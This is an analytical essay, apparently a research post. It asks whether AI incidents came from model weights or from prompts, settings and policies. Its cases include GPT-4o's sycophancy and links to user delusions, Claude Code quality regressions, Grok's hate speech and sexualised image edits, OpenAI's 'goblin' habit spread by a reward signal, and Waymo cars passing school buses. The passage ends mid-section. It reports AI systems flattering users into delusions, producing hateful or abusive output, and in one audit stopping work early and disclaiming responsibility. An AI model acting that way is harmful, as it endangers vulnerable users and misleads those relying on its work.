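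It is less clear how much of the effect came from the weights. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as writing that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". If so, OpenAI launched HH with a faulty system prompt and fixed the prompt before restoring GG.

In principle, that order of events could separate the two causes. Users had HH with the original prompt from launch until the patch on Sunday night, and HH with a new prompt after it, so a change that night would be due to the prompt. A further change on Monday or Tuesday would be due to the weights, provided that GG came back with the patched prompt. OpenAI did not say whether it did in either of its accounts, and HH ran with the patched prompt for only about a day before OpenAI finished withdrawing it. Replaying the same conversations on both versions with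 both prompts would be a better test, but an outsider would need access to HH.

Free users went back to GG before paid users did, which allows another comparison. While paid users still had HH, the difference between the two groups' trends could show the effect of the change. This would work for flattery, which appears in the next reply, but not for a delusion that takes weeks to develop.

#### Missing counts of harm

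OpenAI published no incident counts from before, during or after the update. It had enough users to measure common signs of harm, since 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 0.07% of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, the share OpenAI later reported for GPT-5's users, that would be 350,000 people. A 5% increase caused by HH would add 17,500, while chance alone would typically move the count by about 600. Ordinary changes from week to week might be larger than this chance variation, but OpenAI could have estimated them from earlier weeks.

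However, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It could still search the old conversations if it has kept them. The rate of such signs should be calculated per user rather than per message, because HH seemed to make people use ChatGPT more often.

Even complete counts would show only how HH compared with GG, which had its own problems. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI still went back to GG to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. If GG caused many of the delusions, incidents might barely have fallen after the rollback.

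### Lopez's dating of the delusion cases

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some crises would have happened without a chatbot. If 20 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, ChatGPT's 500 million users would have about 2,000 such episodes a week even if it had no effect on them. The number of cases therefore can't establish that ChatGPT caused any of them. ChatGPT's messages to users are stronger evidence against it, such as its claim to an accountant that he was living in a simulated reality.

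If one version caused many of these cases, they should become more common after its release. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) tries to date a related group of cases. Lopez looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, for what the post calls "spiral personas". Typically, a user believes they have awakened a conscious being in ChatGPT. The persona has a name, writes about spirals and recursion, and encourages the user to spread its writings. Lopez considers psychosis a related but distinct problem and thinks most of these users were not psychotic, so the dates may not apply to the cases in the Times.

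Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025, a little in the following months, and a sudden increase at the start of April, about three weeks before HH. Lopez therefore suspects the update of 27 March, which produced GG. Another possible cause is a feature introduced on 10 April that let ChatGPT draw on past conversations. Users credited it with strengthening their personas, but it came after the increase had begun.

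The suspects overlap, which limits what any comparison of dates can establish:

| Dates in 2025 | Version of GPT-4o | Memory of past chats | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January to 26 March | January update | No | Image generation, in the last few days |
| 27 March to 9 April | GG, reaching paid users first | No | |
| 10 to 23 April | GG | Yes | |
| 24 to 27 April | HH | Yes | Faulty system prompt |
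| 28 to 29 April | HH, then GG | Yes | Patched system prompt |
| 30 April to 6 August | GG | Yes | Adjustment to system prompt on 12 May |

An investigator could estimate the effect of memory by comparing GG in early April with GG after 10 April. The table has no period of HH without memory, so the dates alone can't establish whether HH was dangerous by itself or only in combination with memory. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. HH also changed how ChatGPT decided when to save memories.

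HH was the main version for only about 4 of the 133 days between 27 March and GPT-5's release on 7 August, and GG was the main version for most of the rest. If cases began at a constant rate under each version, HH could have caused half of them only if its daily rate was about 32 times GG's. That is possible, but it would be a very large difference between two versions that both flattered users.

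### Problems with the dates

Lopez searched for cases by hand and judged which ones counted. Many users posted about their persona in May and dated its awakening to April, so the start dates often depend on memory. An error of two weeks could move a case from before the memory feature to after it, or from GG to HH.

Publicity probably did not create the early April date. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found no press report of psychosis linked to ChatGPT before a Rolling Stone article in May. By then, the late April update was notorious, so people who misremembered when their experience began would more likely have dated it to late April. Publicity could still have led more people to describe their experiences on Reddit, which would have made spring cases easier to find than similar cases from 2024.

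User growth is also unlikely to explain the whole increase. ChatGPT went from 500 million weekly users in April to 800 million later in the year. If that took about six months, the average was about 8% a month, far too slow to produce a sudden surge. But growth may not have been steady. The March update arrived in the same week as GPT-4o's image generator, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4o just got better, although I’m yet to notice a difference*. If the image generator attracted many new users at once, some of them may later have had long conversations about consciousness.

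The March update reached paid users at once and was due to reach free users over the next few weeks, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users*. If GG was the cause, cases should have increased first among paid users. Checking for this would be a much better test than looking at the date when cases increased overall, because image generation and news coverage would not necessarily have followed the same schedule. Lopez's post does not separate paid users from free users.

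#### Cases before the March update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other leaders received a surge of strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. GG was available only for the last five days of that month, so unless all the emails came then, an earlier version was already having this effect on some people. A few users may also have received GG early in an A/B test, but OpenAI has not said how many people tried it or when.

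The date of first contact also matters in individual cases. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. HH cannot have prompted those conversations because they began before its release. Other versions are harder to rule out, since he had used ChatGPT since 2024 and the model changed during that time.

#### Personas that spread between users

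The usual comparison assumes that one person's case doesn't cause another's, but many of these users shared prompts, called "seeds", meant to awaken the same kind of persona. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5 and found that about half worked. In the few transcripts Lopez could find, the user had often started with a seed.

Spread between users can make an increase look sudden even if nothing changed that week. Suppose five people awaken a persona in the middle of February, and the number of new cases doubles every week as users share seeds. By the end of March there would be 320 new cases a week. Anyone looking for a cause would probably suspect an update from late March, even though the spread began six weeks earlier.

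Weekly counts could help distinguish these explanations, but Lopez describes the trend without giving them. If cases doubled every week, their logarithm would follow a straight line through 27 March, while a new cause would add a jump or make the line steeper. Spread would also weaken the effect of a rollback, because people could keep using seeds written under HH after OpenAI restored GG.

Other chatbots provide a rough comparison group. If general excitement about conscious AI had caused the increase, it should also have affected their users. Lopez found almost no cases that began outside ChatGPT, although one person apparently used only DeepSeek, starting in early April. This supports the idea that GPT-4o was particularly likely to produce these personas. But ChatGPT had many more users than most rivals, and searching for spirals and similar symbols could miss delusions that took a different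 form with other models.

### Evidence from forums, chat logs and lawsuits

Dai and colleagues used a less selective source, 137,154 posts from the r/ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025, and had a language model label each post by subject. Posts about attachment to ChatGPT rose from 0.6% in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Posts about AI consciousness rose from 1.5% to a peak of 2.8% over the same period.

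The peaks match Lopez's dating to the month, but they can't identify the update, because Dai and colleagues averaged the data over 30 days and the March update, memory feature and HH all arrived within 29 days. Dai and colleagues also allowed the trend to change only at 12 major releases. With that restriction, the rise in posts about attachment and therapy began in May 2024, when GPT-4o first came out. Emotional use of ChatGPT was therefore already growing under several earlier versions of GPT-4o.

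These posts are a poor measure of harm. Someone who finds ChatGPT helpful for anxiety counts towards the therapy total, and people may stop posting about an experience once it no longer seems new. Posts about consciousness became less common after April even though GG remained in use until August. Fewer people may have had such experiences, or users may have moved to other forums. Lopez describes users setting up their own forums after moderators removed their posts.

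*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzed chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, including the logs later replayed in DelusionEval. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8%. But GPT-4o also handled most ChatGPT queries, 65% by an estimate Lopez cites. If it had the same share of all chats during the period the logs cover, it would have appeared in these logs about 2.3 times as often as other models did, relative to overall use.

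That ratio is very uncertain. The participants came from a support group, public announcements and personal referrals, and the researchers could not tell which model nine of them had used. They considered the data insufficient to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5 and found that GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusional behaviour.

Seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 included allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. They have a similar limitation as evidence, because people who sue are not a random sample of users and allegations don't establish cause. However, a court could obtain OpenAI's record of which version produced each message, which researchers lack. Plaintiffs might also use an earlier version as evidence that OpenAI had a safer alternative.

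Tests of the models are stronger evidence that GPT-4o itself contributed, because they don't depend on anyone's memory of a date. When researchers replayed harmful conversations, GPT-4o gave delusional replies about three times as often as GPT-5.4. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns in longer conversations. GPT-4o probably made some users' delusions worse. None of these tests compared GG with HH, so they don't show which update mattered more.

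### After GPT-4o's removal

If GPT-4o caused many of the cases, removing it should have reduced them. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 but brought GPT-4o back a few days later after users protested. Lopez saw a clear decline in spiral personas from August and some users returning to their old interests, though new cases continued to appear.

This supports the case against GPT-4o, but other explanations are possible. Some users had recovered before August, often after catching the persona in an obvious lie. By then, more people had also heard about delusions linked to chatbots. Lopez published the post in September, so late reporting may explain part of the apparent fall in new cases, though not why existing users lost interest.

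OpenAI's figures also date from after GPT-5's release. In a sample of conversations, the company found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Without the same measurements for April, these figures can't show whether GPT-5 helped. Some of these people would have had symptoms whichever model they used.

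Removing GPT-4o could also cause distress. Dai and colleagues examined 1,332 posts on r/ChatGPT from the week after GPT-5's release that complained about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 (30.5%) involved emotional attachment or support. Other users had practical objections. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that some posts from the campaign to bring GPT-4o back described losing ways of working built around the model. A count of complaints would combine these groups with people whose mental health had worsened.

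*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the immediate effects of such changes across several services. It lists 30 events that disrupted people's relationships with chatbots, including HH's release and GPT-4o's withdrawal. For the 19 events with enough Reddit data, it compares posts from the 90 days before each change with those from the 14 days after, using three unrelated forums to help account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the disruptions.

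The results are averages across events, so they don't give the effect of removing GPT-4o. Posts can also express more distress without more people coming to harm. Still, the results reveal a problem with using a withdrawal to measure how dangerous a model was. Suppose a model causes 40 of the 100 mental health incidents that occur each week. Removing it prevents those 40, but the loss causes 50 others in each of the next two weeks. The weekly total rises to 110 for two weeks, then falls to 60. An investigator who stopped after two weeks would conclude that the model had been protecting people.

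GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT in February 2026 would allow a longer follow-up. OpenAI could track its remaining users, count serious incidents for several months before and after the announcement, and compare the counts with those for similar users who had already moved to newer models. This would still not show whether GG or HH had done more harm the previous spring.

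## When prompts, settings and policies change along with the model

OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update with a faulty system prompt, so users got new weights and new instructions on the same day. Such combined changes are common because developers retune the software around each model before a release. Sometimes users blame the model for a change that it did little to cause.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

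In the spring of 2026 many Claude Code users became convinced that the model had got worse. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic added notices telling users they could switch back, but most stayed on medium. On 7 April the company made high effort the default again.

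On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, in version 2.1.101.

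The last change came on 16 April, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7. The new model tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. The line also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which the two earlier changes had affected. Anthropic removed it on 20 April, in version 2.1.116.

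| Dates in 2026 | Default effort for Opus 4.6 | Bug deleting reasoning | Length limit | Newest Opus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Medium | No | No | 4.6 |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium | Yes | No | 4.6 |
| 7 to 9 April | High | Yes | No | 4.6 |
| 10 to 15 April | High | No | No | 4.6 |
| 16 to 19 April | High | No | Yes | 4.7 |
| From 20 April | High | No | No | 4.7 |

What users noticed depended on their settings and habits. Someone who kept the default effort and finished every session in one sitting would have noticed a decline in early March and a recovery on 7 April, while someone who had set the effort to high and often came back to old sessions would have noticed nothing until 26 March. Together, their complaints look like one long decline with no clear beginning. Anthropic's staff at first struggled to distinguish the reports from ordinary complaints, and neither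 their own use of the tool nor their tests reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the caching bug, whose cause took more than a week to find.

Deployers who used the same models through the API, with their own software, provide a comparison group. If the weights had got worse, these deployers should have noticed too, but Anthropic says the API was unaffected. This suggests that the harness caused the problem. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) also concludes that the models were not to blame.

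The caching bug also had a sharp cut-off that Anthropic could use to measure the bug's effect. Between 26 March and 10 April, a session idle for 65 minutes had the bug and one idle for 55 minutes did not, although both had the same model, prompt and default effort. This is a regression discontinuity in idle time instead of calendar time. Willison had 11 sessions open that had been idle for an hour or more, so there was probably plenty of data.

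#### The length limit and Opus 4.7

Anyone who compared Opus 4.6 in the week before 16 April with Opus 4.7 in the four days after it would have attributed the effect of the length limit to the new weights. Suppose the new weights raised the share of coding tasks completed by 3 percentage points and the length limit lowered it by 3 points. Users would have concluded that Opus 4.7 was no better than Opus 4.6.

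Anthropic's engineers found the problem through ablation, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and rerunning evaluations. They used a broader set of evaluations than before the release, when several weeks of testing had shown no regression. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because both models lost about the same amount, the line was probably harmful in itself, not just in combination with Opus 4.7. The 3% may be a little too high, since Anthropic reported the evaluation that showed a drop and the others may have shown less.

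Users had little chance of measuring an effect that small. If a model normally passes 60% of its tasks, detecting a fall to 57% takes about 4,200 independent attempts with each prompt. A public tracker that runs 50 tasks a day would have collected 200 results in the four days the limit lasted.

To compare the two models without the limit, an investigator can leave out those four days and set 10 to 15 April against the period from 21 April. That still doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because by 23 April Claude Code ran Opus 4.7 at a default effort of xhigh, one step above the Opus 4.6 default. The removal date is also in some doubt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) relays a Reddit user's report that the instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

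#### An outside audit of 6,852 sessions

Before Anthropic published its findings, benvanik (2026) posted *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an audit of one heavy user's logs from 30 January to 1 April. InfoQ attributes the audit to Stella Laurenzo. Claude itself wrote the text, using 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. The main finding was that the model had stopped reading code before changing it.

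| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files the model had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

The audit attributed the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from the logs. The change affected 1.5% of reasoning blocks on 5 March, 58% on 8 March, when users reported the decline, and all of them by 12 March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that it affected only what users could see. The audit's own figures support Cherny, since by its estimate the model's reasoning was already 67% shorter by late February, before any of it was hidden. The hiding also began a day after Anthropic lowered the default effort, so the dates alone could not have been used to separate the effects of the two changes.

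Those figures also fit poorly with Anthropic's explanation. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. Cherny pointed to the launch of Opus 4.6, which introduced "adaptive thinking" on 9 February. This default setting lets the model decide how long to reason. If the user switched to Opus 4.6 at its launch, the weights and the setting changed together just before much of the decline. Claude Code lets users turn adaptive thinking off, so a user could have run Opus 4.6 with and without it to measure the setting's effect.

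But the audit's baseline period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each later period, and the weekly figure fell from 21.8 to 6.3 during the baseline. The user's work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February to five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. The audit also counts how often a script caught Claude stopping early or disclaiming responsibility. The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote it in response to that behaviour, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script didn't exist yet.

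InfoQ judged that the reported symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes. That is a fair description of the type of symptoms, since a model that reasons less will probably also read less, but it overstates the match in timing. Most of the decline came before the first change, and the logs end two weeks before the length limit took effect.

### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI blamed changed instructions for two notorious failures of Grok. After the posts about an alleged white genocide in May 2025, the company said that someone had changed the prompt of Grok's account on X without authorisation at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May, according to a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI's explanation is convincing, because the behaviour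 began suddenly, kept to one subject and stopped within hours.

The July failure is harder to attribute because several things changed within a week. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI edited Grok's published instructions to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a separate software update began adding an old set of instructions to the prompt. The next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the account's replies that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update, and launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Someone with only weekly counts of offensive posts would have seen them fall just as the new model arrived.

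xAI's statement, copied in *Groks instructies*, calls the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Its engineers removed instructions to see which ones mattered, and identified three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, another to understand the tone and context of a post, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they made Grok go along with whatever the people in a thread had already written, including hate speech. After deleting the old instructions, xAI simulated the threads that had set Grok off and confirmed that the problem was gone.

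That is good evidence that the instructions made the difference between 7 and 8 July. xAI's statement that no other service using its models was affected adds less support than it seems to, because those services weren't answering the same hateful threads on X. The company published no figures from its removal tests, and its statement does not separate the effect of the weekend's edit from that of the old instructions. The statement also doesn't establish that the weights were irrelevant, since a different model with the same three lines might have declined to join in. A simple test would have been to give the prompt and the threads to a few other models.

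#### Old prompts on one model

The New York Times tested Grok by changing only its system prompt. Its reporters used the API to run the model with past versions of the prompt and asked it 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) relays the finding that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third.

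These counts alone are weak evidence of an overall shift. If 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. The pattern by subject is more informative, because the moves to the right were mostly on government and the economy and the moves to the left were mostly on social issues. The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which lacks these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The test was possible only because xAI had begun publishing its prompts after the May incident, a measure Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

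The July incident also affected the next model, Grok 4. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). xAI responded by adjusting the prompt. Grok 4's weights and search tool contributed to those replies, but the replies would not have happened without the earlier incident. A comparison of the two models would still count them against Grok 4.

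#### Image editing in January 2026

Policies and publicity can change the number of incidents without any change to the model or the prompt. Grok's account on X posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025. Elon Musk then shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They estimate that at least 41% of these were sexualised images of women. Much of the fourteenfold rise came from more people asking for images, and a count of harmful images can't separate that from changes in how Grok responded to each request.

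X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The share of images that are harmful is a better measure of Grok's behaviour than the number. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 53% of sampled images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, compared with fewer than 10% of those from 13 and 14 January.

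The share had therefore fallen by the time X announced the block. AI Forensics suspects that X had already added safeguards. The paywall could also have lowered the share by changing who requested images, because verified users made 22% of the images before it and virtually all afterwards. For that to explain the whole fall, under 10% of verified users' images would have had to show minimal attire before the paywall, compared with about 65% of everyone else's. Such a gap seems unlikely, and splitting the first sample by account type would show whether it existed.

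The new rules also had gaps. Matthews (2026) reports that the day after the announcement, free users could still alter pictures through an edit button on X, and that the rules did not cover the standalone Grok site at all. Counts on X would have missed anyone who moved to that site and did the same harm there.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is one of the few public accounts that trace a behaviour from a product back to a particular step in training, though the behaviour was mostly harmless. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The numbers were small enough that OpenAI did not investigate further. After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, the company looked at which users were seeing these words.

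The "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt users could choose that asked for playful language, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That made mentions nearly 80 times as frequent per response as elsewhere. Some of that difference could come from the users, since people who pick a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more than others do. Still, an investigator who stopped at this point would have blamed the prompt and expected mentions to fall by about two thirds once it was removed.

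OpenAI also suspected the training, because the habit had grown from one model to the next. It looked for the source in several steps:

1. It compared answers to the same training task that did and did not contain "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give the creature versions higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. With no preference, the figure should be near 50%.
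2. It measured how often the words appeared over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had applied the reward only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it, so the habit had spread.
3. It searched the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning and found many examples with goblins and gremlins in them. Earlier models had written text with the habit, and training on such text can strengthen it in the next model. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become habits too.

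After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking used the words less often. The model hadn't changed, so the drop can be attributed to removing the prompt. GPT-5.5 then launched without the personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. The Nerdy prompt can't explain that increase. The most likely explanation is GPT-5.5's training data, because the model had begun training before OpenAI found the cause.

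The evidence that the reward signal caused the model to use creature words such as "goblin" is strong but indirect. Training the same model twice, once with the signal and once without, would test this properly, but a developer is unlikely to pay for a second training run over such a minor problem. OpenAI instead removed the signal and filtered the creature words out of later training data.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction that discouraged talk of goblins, so counts from Codex understate the tendency in the weights. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can repeat the removal test. An outsider's quick check, *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, found no goblins in about an hour of simple one-message chats, either with no system prompt or with the one from Codex. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, because a word can become nearly three times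 as common and still be too rare to appear in an hour of chats.

### The four combinations of model and prompt

A tester can separate the effects of a model and a prompt by running each model with each prompt. In the table, the support chatbot gets a new model and a new system prompt on the same day. The figures are hypothetical and show incidents per 100,000 sessions.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
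|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8 (the starting point) | 10 (the prompt alone adds 2) |
| New model | 11 (the model alone adds 3) | 20 (both together add 12) |

Live traffic before and after the update gives only the 8 and the 20. The other two cells are needed to divide up the increase of 12, and here the separate effects add up to only 5. The remaining 7 is the interaction, the part that appears only when both changes are present:

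interaction = (new model, new prompt) − (new model, old prompt) − (old model, new prompt) + (old model, old prompt) = 20 − 11 − 10 + 8 = 7

An incident can depend on the new prompt and the new model together. For example, a shop might tell its chatbot to settle complaints itself and, at the same time, switch to a model that is readier to promise refunds. The old model would mostly recite the returns policy with either prompt. The new model with the old prompt would pass difficult customers to the staff. Only the new model with the new prompt would promise refunds that the shop doesn't offer.

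When the model and prompt interact, the number of incidents the new model causes depends on the prompt. The new model adds 3 under the old prompt and 10 under the new one. The 3 is the relevant figure for a deployer that intends to keep the old prompt, and the 10 for one that has already adopted the new prompt and is deciding whether to upgrade the model. Averaging would assign 6.5 incidents to the model and 5.5 to the prompt, but no actual deployment would match those numbers.

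Whether the prompt and training interact also depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Suppose mentions per 100,000 responses doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 with the prompt and from 10 to 20 without it. The ratio is the same in both conditions, but training added 1,000 mentions with the prompt and 10 without it. The difference is usually more useful for assessing harm because it reflects how many more people are affected.

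Anthropic's length limit is the best-documented case because the company tested Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both with and without it. Scores dropped equally for the two models, so that evaluation shows no sign of an interaction between the limit and the model. Live traffic also included all four combinations, since the limit applied to both models from 16 to 20 April and to neither afterwards. Comparing them would be less reliable, because users chose which model to run.

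In each of the other cases, results are missing for one combination of model and prompt. Nobody has published results for Grok 4 with the instructions that triggered its predecessor's behavior, so it isn't known whether the new model would have responded the same way. In the goblin case, the missing combination is GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy prompt, which OpenAI could test by running the new model with the old prompt.

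Incident counts will rarely be enough to measure an interaction, because the estimate combines four noisy rates. With equal numbers of sessions in each cell, its standard error is twice that of the model's average effect. Measuring the interaction as precisely therefore takes four times as many sessions. Fixed tests and replays are more practical, and they don't expose customers to the worst combination. The number of combinations doubles with each change, so Claude Code's three changes and the new Opus model make 16.

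### Making changes that can be separated later

The simplest remedy is to change one thing at a time. If Anthropic had introduced the length limit a week after Opus 4.7, the timing of any drop in quality would have shown which change caused it. Anthropic now promises gradual rollouts and a waiting period for any change that might make the model less capable. A week's gap is enough to find the cause of a frequent problem such as bad code, but not of an incident that happens once in 100,000 sessions. For rare incidents, a large provider could randomly assign users to the old or new model, with or without the length limit, over the same weeks.

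Anthropic also said it would limit changes meant for one model to that model. This would have protected users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 from an instruction written for Opus 4.7. But it makes attribution harder, because if each prompt is used only with its own model, live traffic contains only two of the four combinations of two models and two prompts. Someone would have to test the other two separately.

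Keeping dated versions of every prompt makes such tests possible later. The published file may not be enough. In Grok's July failure, the update added its instructions at a later stage, where outsiders could not see them. A safer log records the complete text that reached the model, or a fingerprint of it, along with the effort setting, the tool version and which model did each part of the work. InfoQ relays complaints that Claude Code sends some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and shows this only in its detailed logs.

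Testers also need a way to notice changes they weren't looking for, since Anthropic's first set of evaluations missed the effect of the length limit. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give two models the same prompts and have a language model propose differences between their answers. Another model then tests each proposed difference by using it to guess which model wrote new answers. To check the method, they gave one copy of a Gemini model a persona through its prompt and left the other copy alone. They tried 36 personas, four times each, and the method identified the persona in every run. The two copies had the same weights, so a clear difference found this way isn't evidence of a change in the weights unless the tester gave both models the same instructions.

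Removal tests can then narrow the cause down to a single line, but running many of them produces false alarms. Removing 40 lines one at a time and running five evaluations each time gives 200 comparisons, and about 10 will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Pope and colleagues correct for this, and a tester with fewer resources can rerun the apparent hits on fresh questions.

Removing one line at a time can also make a harmful line look harmless. If two lines each tell a chatbot to be brief, for example, removing either one may change nothing. Anthropic found that its length limit did damage in combination with other prompt changes, and single removals can miss such combined effects. It therefore helps to restore the whole old prompt first. If the behaviour goes away, the tester can add the new lines back one by one until it returns.

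## Software updates and incident counts in self-driving cars

Before-and-after comparisons are easier for self-driving cars than for chatbots. A US recall report gives the dates of the faulty software and of its replacement, and police and school districts count failures without waiting for a user to complain. But one release of driving software can change several parts of the system, so a change in the count reflects the whole release rather than one set of weights.

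### Waymo's school bus violations in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the school district, Austin ISD, put the average at 1.5 violations a week.

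The district's counting method suits a comparison over time. All 519 of its buses carry cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes how software picks out possible violations, the camera company's staff filter them, and the district's police decide whether to ticket the owner. News coverage of Waymo can't make a camera more likely to record a Waymo car, although it might make the reviewers examine the footage more closely.

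Comparisons between cities are less reliable. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) suggests that Austin has most of the known cases partly because its buses have cameras.

#### The fault and its cause

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. From then on, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed, so the fault came from an interaction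 between the two, like those between a new model and a new prompt.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told The Verge that the violations had "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture". She suspects a shift towards end-to-end learning, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving decisions. In its report, Waymo names a narrower change, which may or may not have been part of such a shift.

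Waymo linked only 12 tickets to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. At least 7 of Austin's 19 violations therefore had another cause, or one that Waymo had not traced. Education Week (2026) also reports violations in Atlanta going back to May 2025, three months before the release, so Waymo cars could evidently pass school buses illegally without this fault.

#### The date of the fix

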